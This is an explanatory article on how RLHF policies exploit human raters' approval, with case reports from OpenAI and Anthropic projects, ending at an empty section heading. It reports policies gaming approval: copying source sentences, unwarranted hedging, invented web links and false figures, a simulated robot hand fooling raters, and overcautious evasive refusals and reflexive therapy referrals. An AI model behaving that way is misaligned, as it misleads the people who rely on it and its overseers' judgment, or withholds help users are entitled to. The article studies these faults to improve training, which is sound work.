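# Changing rater guidelines and rater pools after models exploit human approval

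## How human approval becomes a reward, and what can be changed on the raters' side

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. The model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This makes its output fluent but gives it no particular tendency to be helpful or correct. Developers usually follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning on answers that people wrote. They then pay people, called raters, to compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give one reason for adding this stage, which is that picking the better answer is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

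In a real comparison from their survey, someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The rater picked the longer answer, which was also the right one. But the label records only the choice. The rater may have known the name, or may have known nothing about South Africa and liked the caveat and the full sentences.

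Raters cannot judge everything a model writes during training, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, on the raters' choices and uses it to score outputs in their place. The model that trains against those scores is called the policy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of this method to language models, the policy produced two million outputs per run, while raters supplied about 60,000 judgments for each summarization model.

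### The two formulas

The usual way to fit a reward model is to minimise, over all the comparisons collected, the quantity

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

where x is the prompt, r is the score that the reward model gives to an answer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If both answers get the same score, σ gives 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, σ gives 88% and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's, by an amount that matches how reliably raters choose it. When seven raters in ten pick answer A over answer B, the best-fitting gap is log(7/3), or about 0.85.

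The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave it unchanged. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness, so a reward model that fits its data perfectly predicts which responses raters pick, whether or not those responses are true or useful.

The policy then trains on a reward with two parts, here in the form that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*:

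R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

The first part is the reward model's score for the answer y. In the second, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives this answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have given it. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is 2.3 times β. The average log ratio over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those on which the reward model was fitted. Without it, language models in RLHF often end up producing nonsensical text that happens to score well.

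A fully trained policy reaches the formula's known optimum, where each answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). For a given β, a fixed advantage in score therefore multiplies an answer's odds by a fixed factor, which grows very quickly as β shrinks.

### Approval, quality and exploits

For example, a rater might have three minutes and no sources to compare two answers about what year the Swedish warship Vasa sank. One answer is just "1628". The other is 1648, with a storm given as the cause and a claim that naval archives confirm the date. She can judge the grammar, detail and tone of each answer, but not the date unless she already knows it.

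Suppose that seven in ten such raters choose the answer with the storm. The approval surface is the approval that raters actually give to each possible output, and here it is higher for the wrong answer than for the right one. An exploit is a kind of output that gets more approval than its quality deserves and that training therefore makes more common. In this example, the exploit is confident detail that nobody can check in three minutes.

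How much more common it becomes follows from the optimum above. Let the starting model give the wrong answer one time in five and the right one otherwise. With β at 0.5, full training lifts the wrong answer to about 58%. With β at 0.1, it lifts the wrong answer above 99.9%. A majority of seven to three among raters has turned into something the policy does nearly every time. (These figures describe the limit, and actual runs can stop short of it. In experiments by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, the policies' response to a changed reward levelled off at about half of what the formula implies.)

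### Two faults with different repairs

A policy can earn high reward for bad output in two ways, which are easy to confuse because their training curves look the same.

One problem is reward-model error, where the reward model mispredicts the raters' preferences. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an early version of their reward model and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training produced summaries that the labelers liked better. With heavier training, the labelers' actual preference fell below the predicted one, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labelers' choices. A later reward model had a milder version of this fault. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, human evaluators recognised the improvement 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored the improved version higher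 only 62.6% of the time.

Training can also go wrong through rater error, where raters approve the wrong thing and the reward model correctly predicts their approval. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which raters watched flat renderings of a simulated robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because from that angle a miss looked like a grasp. A better reward model would have learned the raters' mistaken preference more precisely.

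To tell whether the reward model or the raters are at fault, a developer can show the policy's high-scoring outputs to the same raters under the same guidelines. If the raters reject the outputs, the reward model is at fault, and the remedies are technical: new comparisons of the current policy's outputs, a larger reward model, or a stronger KL penalty. If the raters approve the outputs but someone with sources and a few hours to check finds them wrong, the raters are at fault, and only then does it make sense to change the guidelines or the raters. Clearer guidelines may also make labels more consistent and so easier to fit, but they don't repair a reward model that misscores outputs unlike any in its data.

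Someone other than the original raters has to do the check. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it, since a good result shows only that the model has learned to match their judgments. In the Vasa example, the original raters would give the wrong date a 70% win rate.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) models each label as the true value plus three error terms. The first comes from the item and leads different annotators to make the same mistake. The second comes from the annotator and recurs across sessions, as when someone without medical knowledge twice marks a true claim about vitamin D as false. The third comes from the moment, as when a tired annotator mislabels an item she had labeled correctly the day before. For RLHF, the useful distinction is between shared and idiosyncratic error. Shared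 error is a mistake in approval that all raters in a pool tend to make, probably including trust in a confident tone. Idiosyncratic error is a mistake or taste particular to one rater and independent of the others', such as a dislike of long answers about ships.

The two vocabularies match only loosely. Chew and colleagues tie common mistakes to single ambiguous items, whereas a policy can exploit a feature such as confidence on every prompt. They also allow for tasks that have no single right answer, where disagreement between annotators is not an error.

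### What a developer can change

A developer can make three changes on the human side. The first is to rewrite the rater guidelines, the written instructions on what to reward and how to settle conflicts between criteria. In its InstructGPT project, for instance, OpenAI had to rank helpfulness against truthfulness and harmlessness. The second is to retrain the raters with worked examples, tests and feedback on their labels. The third is to change the rater pool, the set of people whose judgments train one reward model, weighted by how many labels each person supplies.

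For the Vasa question, a new guideline might tell raters to mark down any specific claim they cannot confirm. Retraining might show them twenty confident falsehoods and explain each, and a new rater pool might include historians. It is not clear that any of these changes would work if raters still have three minutes and no sources. Telling raters to reward accuracy does little if they cannot tell which answer is accurate, and a rule against unconfirmed claims would also penalize correct, detailed answers. Casper and colleagues say better practice could address carelessness and poor selection of raters, but they class people's inability to evaluate hard tasks, and the ease of misleading them, as fundamental limits of the method. In one experiment they cite, evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

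Whichever change the developer picks, it reaches the policy only through a sequence of steps, the revision loop:

1. Someone finds an exploit, by reading samples, auditing them against sources or listening to users.
2. The developer changes the guidelines, the raters' training or the pool.
3. Raters label new comparisons under the new arrangement.
4. The developer retrains the reward model on the new labels, with or without the old ones.
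5. The developer trains the policy against the new reward model, and the search for exploits starts again.

A change to rater guidelines or pools can fail to affect the policy at several points. One is that raters can only choose between the answers they see. If the policy has already stopped producing plain answers, both answers in every pair are confident, and raters can't express a preference for plainness. Casper and colleagues write that errors accumulate and become hard to correct once a policy no longer generates diverse alternatives.

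Old labels can also undermine a change of guidelines. They still carry the old approvals, so a developer who pools all the labels trains the new reward model partly on the mistake. Pooling is good practice when the standard of judgment is fixed. Stiennon and colleagues retrained on all the comparisons collected so far. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labeling and retraining and found that pooling the data from all rounds gave much better results than the alternatives they tried, but their standard of judgment never changed.

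The new policy's starting point also matters. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the original supervised model was robust but somewhat limited flexibility, while policies that built on earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

The loop also requires the developer to have raters. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of language-model training, keeps an RLHF stage but takes its reward from an existing open reward model and collects no new human labels, so a developer who follows it has no rater guidelines to change. Liu and colleagues describe other departures from the loop. Direct preference optimization trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, so rater errors affect the policy more directly. Other methods replace the raters' judgments with those of an AI model or with automatic checks of whether an answer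 is correct.

### The evidence, and the experiment that is missing

Evidence on whether such revisions work is scattered across developers' accounts of what they changed, company documents and press reports on raters, experiments that vary raters' instructions or training, mathematical results on pooling judgments, measurements of who the raters are and how much they agree, and figures on how long labeling and training take. Developers keep much of their practice private. Nathan Lambert's textbook, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of the pipeline and reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data.

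No public study found so far runs the whole loop of labeling, reward modeling and policy training with human raters and a control group, but two come close. Wolf and colleagues repeated the loop, but used a large reward model in place of the raters, and its judgments never changed. Wang and colleagues did have a proper control. They edited copies of a reward model by retraining them so that features such as headings and list markers earned more or less than before. They then compared policies trained on these copies with policies trained on a placebo copy, whose scores the retraining was meant to leave unchanged. Over 54 training runs, they correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes in behaviour for which their forecast pointed the same way from every starting policy. They had more difficulty predicting whether an edit would shrink the gap between reward and quality. Their forecast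 ranked the edits correctly over the first 30 steps, but for the artificial edits the order had reversed by step 200. This is good evidence that changing a reward model changes a policy in predictable ways, at least early on, but the study starts from an existing reward model, so it doesn't test changes on the raters' side.

The lack of a control matters because an exploit may fade even if the guidelines stay the same. In a simulation by Wolf and colleagues, over-optimization tended to decline from round to round with only fresh labels on the current policy's outputs and no change in the standard of judgment. A developer who rewrites the guidelines, collects new labels and then sees an exploit fade therefore can't tell which change was responsible. Separating the two effects would take two groups of raters who label the same new outputs, one under the old guidelines and one under the new.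 The developer would then train a reward model and a policy from each set of labels, and judges with access to sources would check what both policies write.

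## A case report on retraining raters: the copied summaries of 2019 and the new labeling process of 2020

OpenAI ran two summarization projects a year apart, with several of the same researchers on both. The raters in the first project approved summaries that the researchers considered poor, so the researchers changed how they chose, taught and supervised raters for the second. This is probably the best-documented before-and-after case of such a change.

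### What the raters of 2019 approved

Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model to summarize Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Raters hired through Scale AI, a labeling company, read each text and picked the best of four summaries. After training on 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. The model copied selectively. It reproduced the first three words of a Reddit post 28.3% of the time overall, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a greeting such as "hi" or "okay".

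The researchers then had three raters per text compare these summaries with human-written references, using 1,024 texts from each source. The majority preferred the policy's summary on 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. Raters also preferred an untrained baseline, the first three sentences of the text, to the human references 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. They narrowly preferred this baseline to the trained policy's summaries too.

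These raters worked under the same instructions as in training and approved of copied text, so the reward model was not wrong about their preferences. It is harder to say whether the raters were wrong to approve, and Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations.

One explanation for the copying is that it is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions listed adding information that was not in the source as a fault, but never mentioned copying. For news, raters also had to mark down quotations that did not appear word for word in the article. The untrained model sometimes copied, and its copied summaries were accurate, so training reinforced copying. The researchers checked summaries of 30 Reddit posts and 30 news articles and found that the copying policy made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. For a policy that mostly paraphrased,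 the counts were 11 and 20 respectively, and the paraphrasing models often swapped names or merged sentences incorrectly.

But they did not think accuracy explained why raters also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Their other explanation was that raters took a shortcut. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is very easy, and judging whether it is the right sentence to keep is much slower. Raters who mainly checked for copying could work quickly, and quality control failed to catch them.

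### Why quality control missed it

Scale's quality control relied on hidden test questions. A few trusted raters labeled outputs of the untrained model, and Scale mixed the questions they agreed on into the freelancers' ordinary work, then removed freelancers who did badly on them. These questions stayed the same while the policy changed, so they came to look different from the real ones. Raters could probably pass many of them by looking for copied sentences, since the untrained model's copies were usually accurate. Labels also went into training almost as soon as raters gave them, so by the time Scale identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that rater's labels.

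The researchers measured agreement only afterwards. Two people picking at random from four summaries would agree 25% of the time. On Reddit posts, two of the researchers agreed 61% of the time, two raters 46%, and a researcher and a rater 38%. (The paper's main text gives 46% for researchers with raters, but the detailed table in the appendix gives it for pairs of raters.) If raters shared a shortcut that the researchers did not use, they would agree with each other more than with the researchers, as they did here. But this is weak evidence of a shared shortcut, because the margins of error are 2 and 5 points and the order was reversed on a separate task about cheerful writing. The questions also came from the untrained model, so these figures show a general mismatch in judgment and don't directly measure disagreement over the copying policy's summaries.

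The researchers also did not publish their own preferences between copied and human-written summaries. They routinely rated outputs themselves but felt uneasy about reporting the results, and made an exception only for the accuracy counts.

An earlier version of the project asked raters to score each output from 1 to 10. The scores drifted during training because raters adjusted to the changing policy's outputs, so a 7 late in training could mean something different from a 7 at the start. Good raters also used the scale differently, and when many scores were 7 or 8, a careless rater could get past the filter with a simple strategy. Asking raters to pick the best of four outputs avoids this drift in the scale, although they can still change their minds about what "best" means.

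### The labeling process of 2020

Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters, discussed their disagreements, and wrote instructions for a larger group. They recruited new raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, and paid them to train on a shared set of examples. After some comparisons, raters immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept raters who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers, and later dismissed the weakest performers.

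Before seeing a post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which brought out ambiguities that someone who already knew the post might miss. They then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale. Other raters also answered between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions, so that the researchers could show raters where they had disagreed. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, come to office hours or discuss hard cases on a video call. The researchers paid them by the hour, which gave them less reason to rush, and collected labels in large batches, partly to make quality easier to control.

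The published excerpt from the new instructions lists six qualities in rough order of importance. The first is whether the summary represents the post well, and the third is accuracy. The list doesn't include copying, so if the new process made raters less fond of copied sentences, it probably did so by teaching them to ask whether a summary conveyed the whole post.

Raters now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures can't be set directly beside those of 2019, because with two summaries instead of four, chance agreement is 50%. A rough correction subtracts chance agreement and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

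2019, rater with researcher: (0.38 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.17

2020, rater with researcher: (0.77 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.54

The same correction gives 0.48 and 0.46 for agreement between researchers. The task seems to have been about as hard for them in both years, so the raters' improvement looks real. But the 77% makes the new process look somewhat better than it was, because it comes from a subset of comparisons between outputs of a supervised model and leaves out cases where either person was indifferent. The researchers estimated 73% over all the training labels. On pairs of summaries from the larger of the two final policies, raters agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, plus or minus 6 points.

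Some of the improvement must also come from selection, since the researchers hired and dismissed raters partly by how well they agreed. They did not report how much raters improved during training, so we can't separate the effect of training from that of selection. Leaving out the labels of raters with poorer agreement did not make the reward model more accurate.

To check whether raters' standards were drifting, the researchers included comparisons between a supervised model's summaries and the human references in most batches. A shift in standards should have changed the share of raters who preferred the references, but that share stayed roughly constant. This was a better safeguard than the 2019 test questions, at least against changes that affect this comparison.

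High agreement with researchers means good labels only if the researchers judge well. Their mistakes are a minor concern for a short Reddit post, which anyone can read in a minute. Such mistakes would matter much more on questions that the researchers could not answer either, because the same training would then teach them to raters.

### How much of the change came from the raters

The 2020 policies copied about as much as the supervised models they started from. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying by the share of a summary's adjacent word pairs that also occur, in the same order, in the source. On Reddit posts, this share was 46% for the larger policy and 53% for the smaller one, compared with 49% for each one's supervised model. In 2019, by contrast, training on human feedback had consistently made models copy more.

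It is tempting to credit the retrained raters, but much else had changed as well:

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Starting point of the main policies | Pretrained model | Model fine-tuned on human-written summaries |
| Training texts | Reddit posts and news articles, in separate runs | Reddit posts only, with stricter filtering |
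| Raters | Freelancers supplied and checked by Scale | Raters recruited from three sources and trained by the researchers |
| Judgment | Best of four summaries | Better of two, with a confidence rating |
| Label collection | Continuous, during training | In batches |

The researchers also altered the training algorithm, for example by giving the policy and the network that estimates future reward separate parameters.

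The most serious rival explanation is the model that training starts from, because Ziegler and colleagues had tested its effect in 2019. When they started from a supervised model and kept the same kind of labels and instructions, the policy copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. Raters still preferred the summaries from the model that copied heavily on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles. The supervised model probably copied so rarely that training had little copying to reinforce, and the KL penalty kept the policy close to that model. So on Reddit, changing the starting model removed most of the copying without any change to the raters.

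It did not remove all of the copying. In those same runs, training still raised the share of Reddit summaries that opened with the post's first three words from 1.5% to 7.9%, so the raters' labels were evidently still moving the policy towards copying. The larger policy of 2020 shows no such shift, which might be because the raters were better. But the two papers measure copying differently, and neither reports a run that would settle the question, such as the 2020 setup with labels from the old process.

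Better evidence about the raters comes from how they judged text that no model wrote. In 2019 they preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the poster's own summary almost every time. In 2020 the raters gave the first two sentences of three sample posts 3, 1 and 2 out of 7 for overall quality, and gave the posters' own summaries 6, 6 and 7, although they gave all three extracts full marks for accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues found more generally that copied extracts did poorly on Reddit. Model size and the training algorithm can't explain this reversal, because the raters were judging sentences copied from the posts.

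### Poor references

Better references may explain part of it. One poster in the 2019 data summarized several paragraphs about a musician as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A rater could reasonably prefer the opening of that post. In 2020 the researchers kept only references of 24 to 48 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and this one would have been far too short. But stricter filtering does not explain why raters gave the copied openings such low scores when judging them on their own. The 2019 raters were probably too easily satisfied with text copied from Reddit posts, even if the 97% figure overstates how badly they judged.

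On news articles, the 2019 raters' preference for copied summaries is much harder to fault, because the retrained raters shared it. They gave an article's first three sentences an average score of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the reference summaries. The copied openings were about 50% longer, which helped them cover more of the article, but after adjusting for length, the researchers still estimated their score at 5.68, above the references.

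Stiennon and colleagues worried that this was an error and looked into it. Raters had put the copied opening ahead by three points or more in 20 of 143 cases, and the reference ahead by that much in only 7. Of the 20 references rated so much lower, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The likely reason is that news sites write these highlights for people who have already seen the headline. One Daily Mail story was about a technology firm that hired pole-dancing robots to draw visitors to an event in London. Its reference describes the robots as made of old car parts, with CCTV cameras for heads, but leaves out the firm and the event. Raters gave the reference 3 and the copied opening 7.

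The researchers concluded that the raters had judged reasonably in these cases. Their check was not blind, because they assessed whether the raters' own explanations made sense, and it covered only the most lopsided cases. Still, it considerably weakens the 2019 argument, in which Ziegler and colleagues inferred that something was wrong with their raters largely because the raters preferred copied text to human-written summaries. For news, that preference is mostly what one would expect from careful people comparing a decent opening paragraph with a bad summary.

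In 2020, the researchers themselves also tended to prefer copied text. When choosing between two summaries from the smaller supervised model, they picked the one with more copied text 62% of the time, and the raters did so 58% of the time. Some preference for copied text is sensible because it was probably more often accurate, so only part of the approval raters gave it in 2019 was undeserved.

The most extreme case, the 98% copying on news, was never retested with retrained raters. Stiennon and colleagues trained only on Reddit posts, mainly because simple copying already did so well on news.

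### Second raters and a rule about length

A later OpenAI project kept many of the same raters and extended the process. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained models to summarize short passages of novels, then to summarize those summaries, and so on until they had a summary of the whole book. A second rater often gave detailed feedback on a finished task, and the first could respond. This seems a sensible way to catch a rater taking a shortcut, provided the second rater doesn't take the same one. But the researchers did not compare work done with and without the feedback, so its effect is unknown.

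Wu and colleagues also changed a guideline because the policies of 2020 had learned to write longer summaries, which raters tended to prefer. Length explained about a third of the larger policy's advantage over its supervised counterpart. Wu and colleagues told raters comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one to pick whichever made better use of its length. They then found that length had no significant effect on judged quality. The new rule may not fully explain this result, since the texts and models were different too, but it had a good chance of working because any rater can see how long a summary is.

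Another new guideline was that summaries, mainly the higher-level ones, should describe larger arcs and themes instead of a series of events. The finished book summaries still often read like lists of events. The researchers pointed to the difficulty of training on the higher-level summaries as a reason, and changing the raters' instructions would not have fixed that.

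## Case reports on instructions: truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness

Raters who judge a general assistant must weigh conflicting criteria, because the most helpful answer to a request can be false or dangerous. OpenAI faced this problem with InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that it trained with RLHF to follow written requests. The prompts came mostly from customers and ranged from requests for short stories to questions about code. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes two sets of rater instructions that settle the conflict in opposite ways.

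The policy learned from labels by raters who put helpfulness to the user first. The raters who judged it in the final evaluation instead put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers said this was what they really cared about.

### The rule for the final evaluation

The evaluation instructions define a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps with the task. A truthful answer is accurate and doesn't mislead. A harmless answer causes no physical, psychological or social harm, which rules out bad real-world advice as well as abuse.

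For most tasks, a rater should rank the more truthful and harmless answer above the more helpful one. But the rater should choose the more helpful answer if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task doesn't seem to be in a high-stakes domain such as therapy, loan applications, or medical or legal advice.

Suppose a parent asks for a week of packed lunches. One answer gives five lunches and a shopping list, but mentions in passing that hummus contains lentils rather than chickpeas. The other only suggests sandwiches and fruit. The detailed answer is much more helpful, its mistake is small, and little depends on it, so the exception applies and the rater should pick it. Now suppose the parent adds that the child is allergic to chickpeas. The request is now partly medical, and the same mistake could put the child in hospital, so the exception no longer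 applies. The rater should pick the vague answer, though one who puts helpfulness first might still pick the detailed one.

The words "much" and "slightly" leave a lot to the rater's judgment. If two answers are about equally helpful but have different faults, the rater should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm a user, or call it a tie if that isn't clear. For borderline cases, the instructions suggest that raters ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

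As in the Vasa example, the rater also has to notice the mistake. A rater who believes hummus contains lentils would pick the five lunches under either set of instructions.

Ouyang and colleagues did not have raters judge the same outputs under both sets of instructions, so it is unclear how much the order changed raters' choices. Under the stricter instructions, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points, and raters who had supplied no training labels had similar preferences. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Putting helpfulness first in training evidently did not prevent large gains in accuracy.

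The drawback of putting helpfulness first is clearer when users ask for something harmful. When prompts explicitly requested toxic text, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. The researchers thought its tendency to follow harmful instructions was perhaps its greatest limitation. Labels that put helpfulness first would tend to produce this behaviour, although the researchers didn't train a model with the opposite priorities for comparison.

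### Why OpenAI did not train on the stricter order

To put harmlessness first in training, the researchers would have had to teach the model to refuse some requests. They were exploring this but saw difficulties. Applications carry different risks, so a developer would probably want to adjust the model's refusals after training. For instance, a company might want toxic sentences to train a toxicity filter, but the same sentences from a public chatbot would do harm. The model might also over-generalize and refuse innocuous requests.

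Raters couldn't settle these questions themselves because they didn't know where a customer would use the output. Earlier in the project, the researchers had asked them whether each output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about the output's eventual use. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether an output denigrated a protected class or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. The researchers revised the guidelines this way to give raters questions they could answer, and did not link the change to an exploit.

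The two orders of priority differ because the researchers wanted to measure qualities they did not yet feel ready to train for. They do not present the switch to truthfulness and harmlessness as a response to an exploit they had discovered. The instructions also changed in other ways during the project, as the researchers gave feedback, fixed confusing passages and worked out what they wanted to measure. They give no dated history of these changes, so readers cannot compare them with changes in the model. They also wrote that the exact effect of different instructions on labels and on the resulting model needed more study.

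### Humility and hedging

During training, the researchers told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, and this instruction may have created an exploit. When they asked the largest InstructGPT model what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. It then listed factors such as the density of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin, and only at the end suggested that the pumpkin might break. The researchers thought the pumpkin would very likely explode.

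They suspected that raters trying to reward humility had rewarded hedging, and that the reward model had learned to do the same. This is plausible because a rater can easily spot a hedge, but has to know how certain the answer is to tell whether the hedge is warranted. Hedging is also sometimes the better choice. GPT-3 answered the same question by claiming that the pumpkin was a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in, and any sensible rater would prefer the hedge to that.

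The raters' bias need not have been large. If they chose the hedged version of an answer 52.5% of the time, the best-fitting difference in score between the two versions would be about 0.1. OpenAI set β, the weight of the KL penalty, at 0.02. At the formula's optimum, this difference would multiply the odds of hedging by e^(0.1/0.02), or about 150. A hedge that appeared in 1% of the starting model's answers would then appear in about 60%. Even if training stops short of the optimum, a preference too slight to notice in the labels could make the policy hedge noticeably more often.

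The explanation remains a suspicion, because the researchers chose the pumpkin prompt to illustrate the problem and did not track such mistakes quantitatively or compare labels collected with and without the instruction. The model could also have learned some of its hedging from the example answers that raters wrote for supervised fine-tuning. But the raters probably understood what OpenAI wanted, since all 19 who responded to a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear.

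The evaluation instructions include an example of unwarranted hedging. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should correct the false premise rather than answer that "it's not totally clear". Such an example could help raters distinguish honest uncertainty from a refusal to commit, at least on facts they know. But because it comes from the evaluation instructions, it may never have influenced the training labels. To reduce hedging, the researchers instead proposed collecting more data on prompts that people had written specifically to make the model fail.

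### Raters who approved of dead links

At Anthropic, raters chatted with an assistant and chose between two possible replies at each turn. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mostly let raters decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. They were firmer about honesty, telling raters that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should try to reward only replies that were both helpful and honest.

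Raters nevertheless often preferred replies with broken web links. The researchers said such links are probably among the easiest lies to expose. A rater can test a link in a few seconds without any expertise.

A page of more detailed instructions covered this problem. It warned that the assistant had no internet access and would often invent websites, and it asked raters to check specific claims. One of its examples was a made-up link to advice on introducing a new dog to a cat. But raters had to follow a link from the basic instructions to reach this page, and the researchers wrote elsewhere that they did not expect much fact-checking. They don't report how many raters read the page or what share of dead links raters approved. The warning may have helped somewhat without solving the problem. The researchers thought their instructions about honesty were presumably why the models improved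 somewhat on honesty, though they had no comparison group.

Pay probably explains part of this. Most of the data came from people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earned a fixed amount per task, and the researchers noted that this encouraged quicker conversations. A rater who tested every link would earn less per hour. If pay was the main obstacle, paying raters to check links, or having the software check them, would probably help more than another warning.

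The reward model that Bai, Jones and colleagues trained on these choices also misjudged honesty. On a set of test comparisons, it made three mistakes with high confidence, each time scoring a sophisticated but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. The worst case was a question about American presidential elections. In one answer, the assistant said it didn't know and suggested a Google search. In the other, it claimed to have done the search and put the number of electors at 270, when there are 538. The reward model scored the second answer much higher.

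This is almost the reverse of InstructGPT's hedging, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked raters to value humility. But it may not reflect the raters' own preferences. Anthropic's researchers had written both answers themselves, and the reward model had learned only from comparisons of model outputs, so it may have misjudged an unfamiliar kind of text.

### How instructions about harm rewarded evasion

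Anthropic collected its harmlessness labels separately. Raters tried to provoke the assistant into saying something harmful, a practice called red teaming, and chose the more harmful of its two replies. For training, the researchers treated the other reply as the better one. A reply such as "I can't answer that" does very well in these comparisons because it is very unlikely to harm anyone.

Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive. They recommended therapy or other professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai, Jones and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and not enough for helpfulness.

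The raters judged these replies correctly, because the researchers had asked them only about harm and an evasive reply is usually the less harmful one. The fault was in the instructions, and any rater who knows to look for a canned refusal can recognise one, so evasiveness is a much better candidate for a new guideline than a false date or an invented statistic.

The old instructions also affected which replies raters saw, because each conversation continued from the reply the rater had chosen. Later turns therefore tended to compare bad replies with worse ones. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, but their data after the first turn did not show the models what such a reply would look like. Relabeling the same conversations under better instructions would not have supplied the missing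 replies.

The researchers partly fixed the problem without changing the labels, by training the policy on a larger share of ordinary helpfulness prompts. They planned to have raters choose the best reply instead of the most harmful one in future work. In early versions of the experiment, though, some raters found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour while also picking the least harmful reply, and often made labeling errors as a result.

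### New wording for the comparison tests

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a later project to build an assistant that was harmless without being evasive. The researchers compared it with older kinds of assistant and gave raters a new instruction for judging harmlessness. If two replies were similarly harmless, raters should prefer the more nuanced, transparent and thoughtful one to the more evasive one. Harmlessness still came first, so a canned refusal would beat a thoughtful reply that explained how to make a weapon.

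The two Anthropic papers differ on the old instruction. Bai, Jones and colleagues write that raters chose the more harmful reply. In the later paper, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues write that raters chose the more harmless one, but in a footnote they mention the request for the more harmful reply as another possible cause of evasiveness. Both descriptions may be partly right, since the researchers had tried more than one version. Either way, raters judged harm alone, and evasive replies would have had the advantage.

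Raters seem to have judged the older kind of assistant quite differently under the new instruction. Its harmlessness ratings fell in the later stages of training, and Bai, Kadavath and colleagues suspect this was because it became increasingly evasive, which raters now marked down. Its lead in harmlessness over an assistant trained only to be helpful was also much smaller than in the earlier project.

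The smaller lead is weak evidence that the wording had an effect, because the new raters came from a different company, Surge AI, and the pretrained models had also improved. The fall during training is somewhat better evidence, since the same instruction applied to the assistant at every stage. But the researchers did not report how raters would have judged those stages under the old wording.

More importantly, the new instruction applied only to these comparison tests. The older kind of assistant was still trained on labels that raters gave under the old instructions, and the researchers think these labels probably led its reward model to reward evasiveness. InstructGPT also used its stricter wording only for evaluation, not for the human labels used to train the policy, so neither project tested whether rewriting the training instructions would fix an exploit.

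This also complicates the main result of *Constitutional AI*. The new assistants learned harmlessness from an AI model's judgments, and raters found them less harmful than older assistants at a given level of helpfulness. But the raters were now looking for non-evasive replies, which the new assistants' training encouraged and the old labels had probably discouraged. Some of the apparent advantage of AI feedback over human feedback may therefore come from the new instructions. Anthropic could have separated the two effects by training another assistant on human labels collected under the new instructions.

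### Rewriting the instructions for an AI judge

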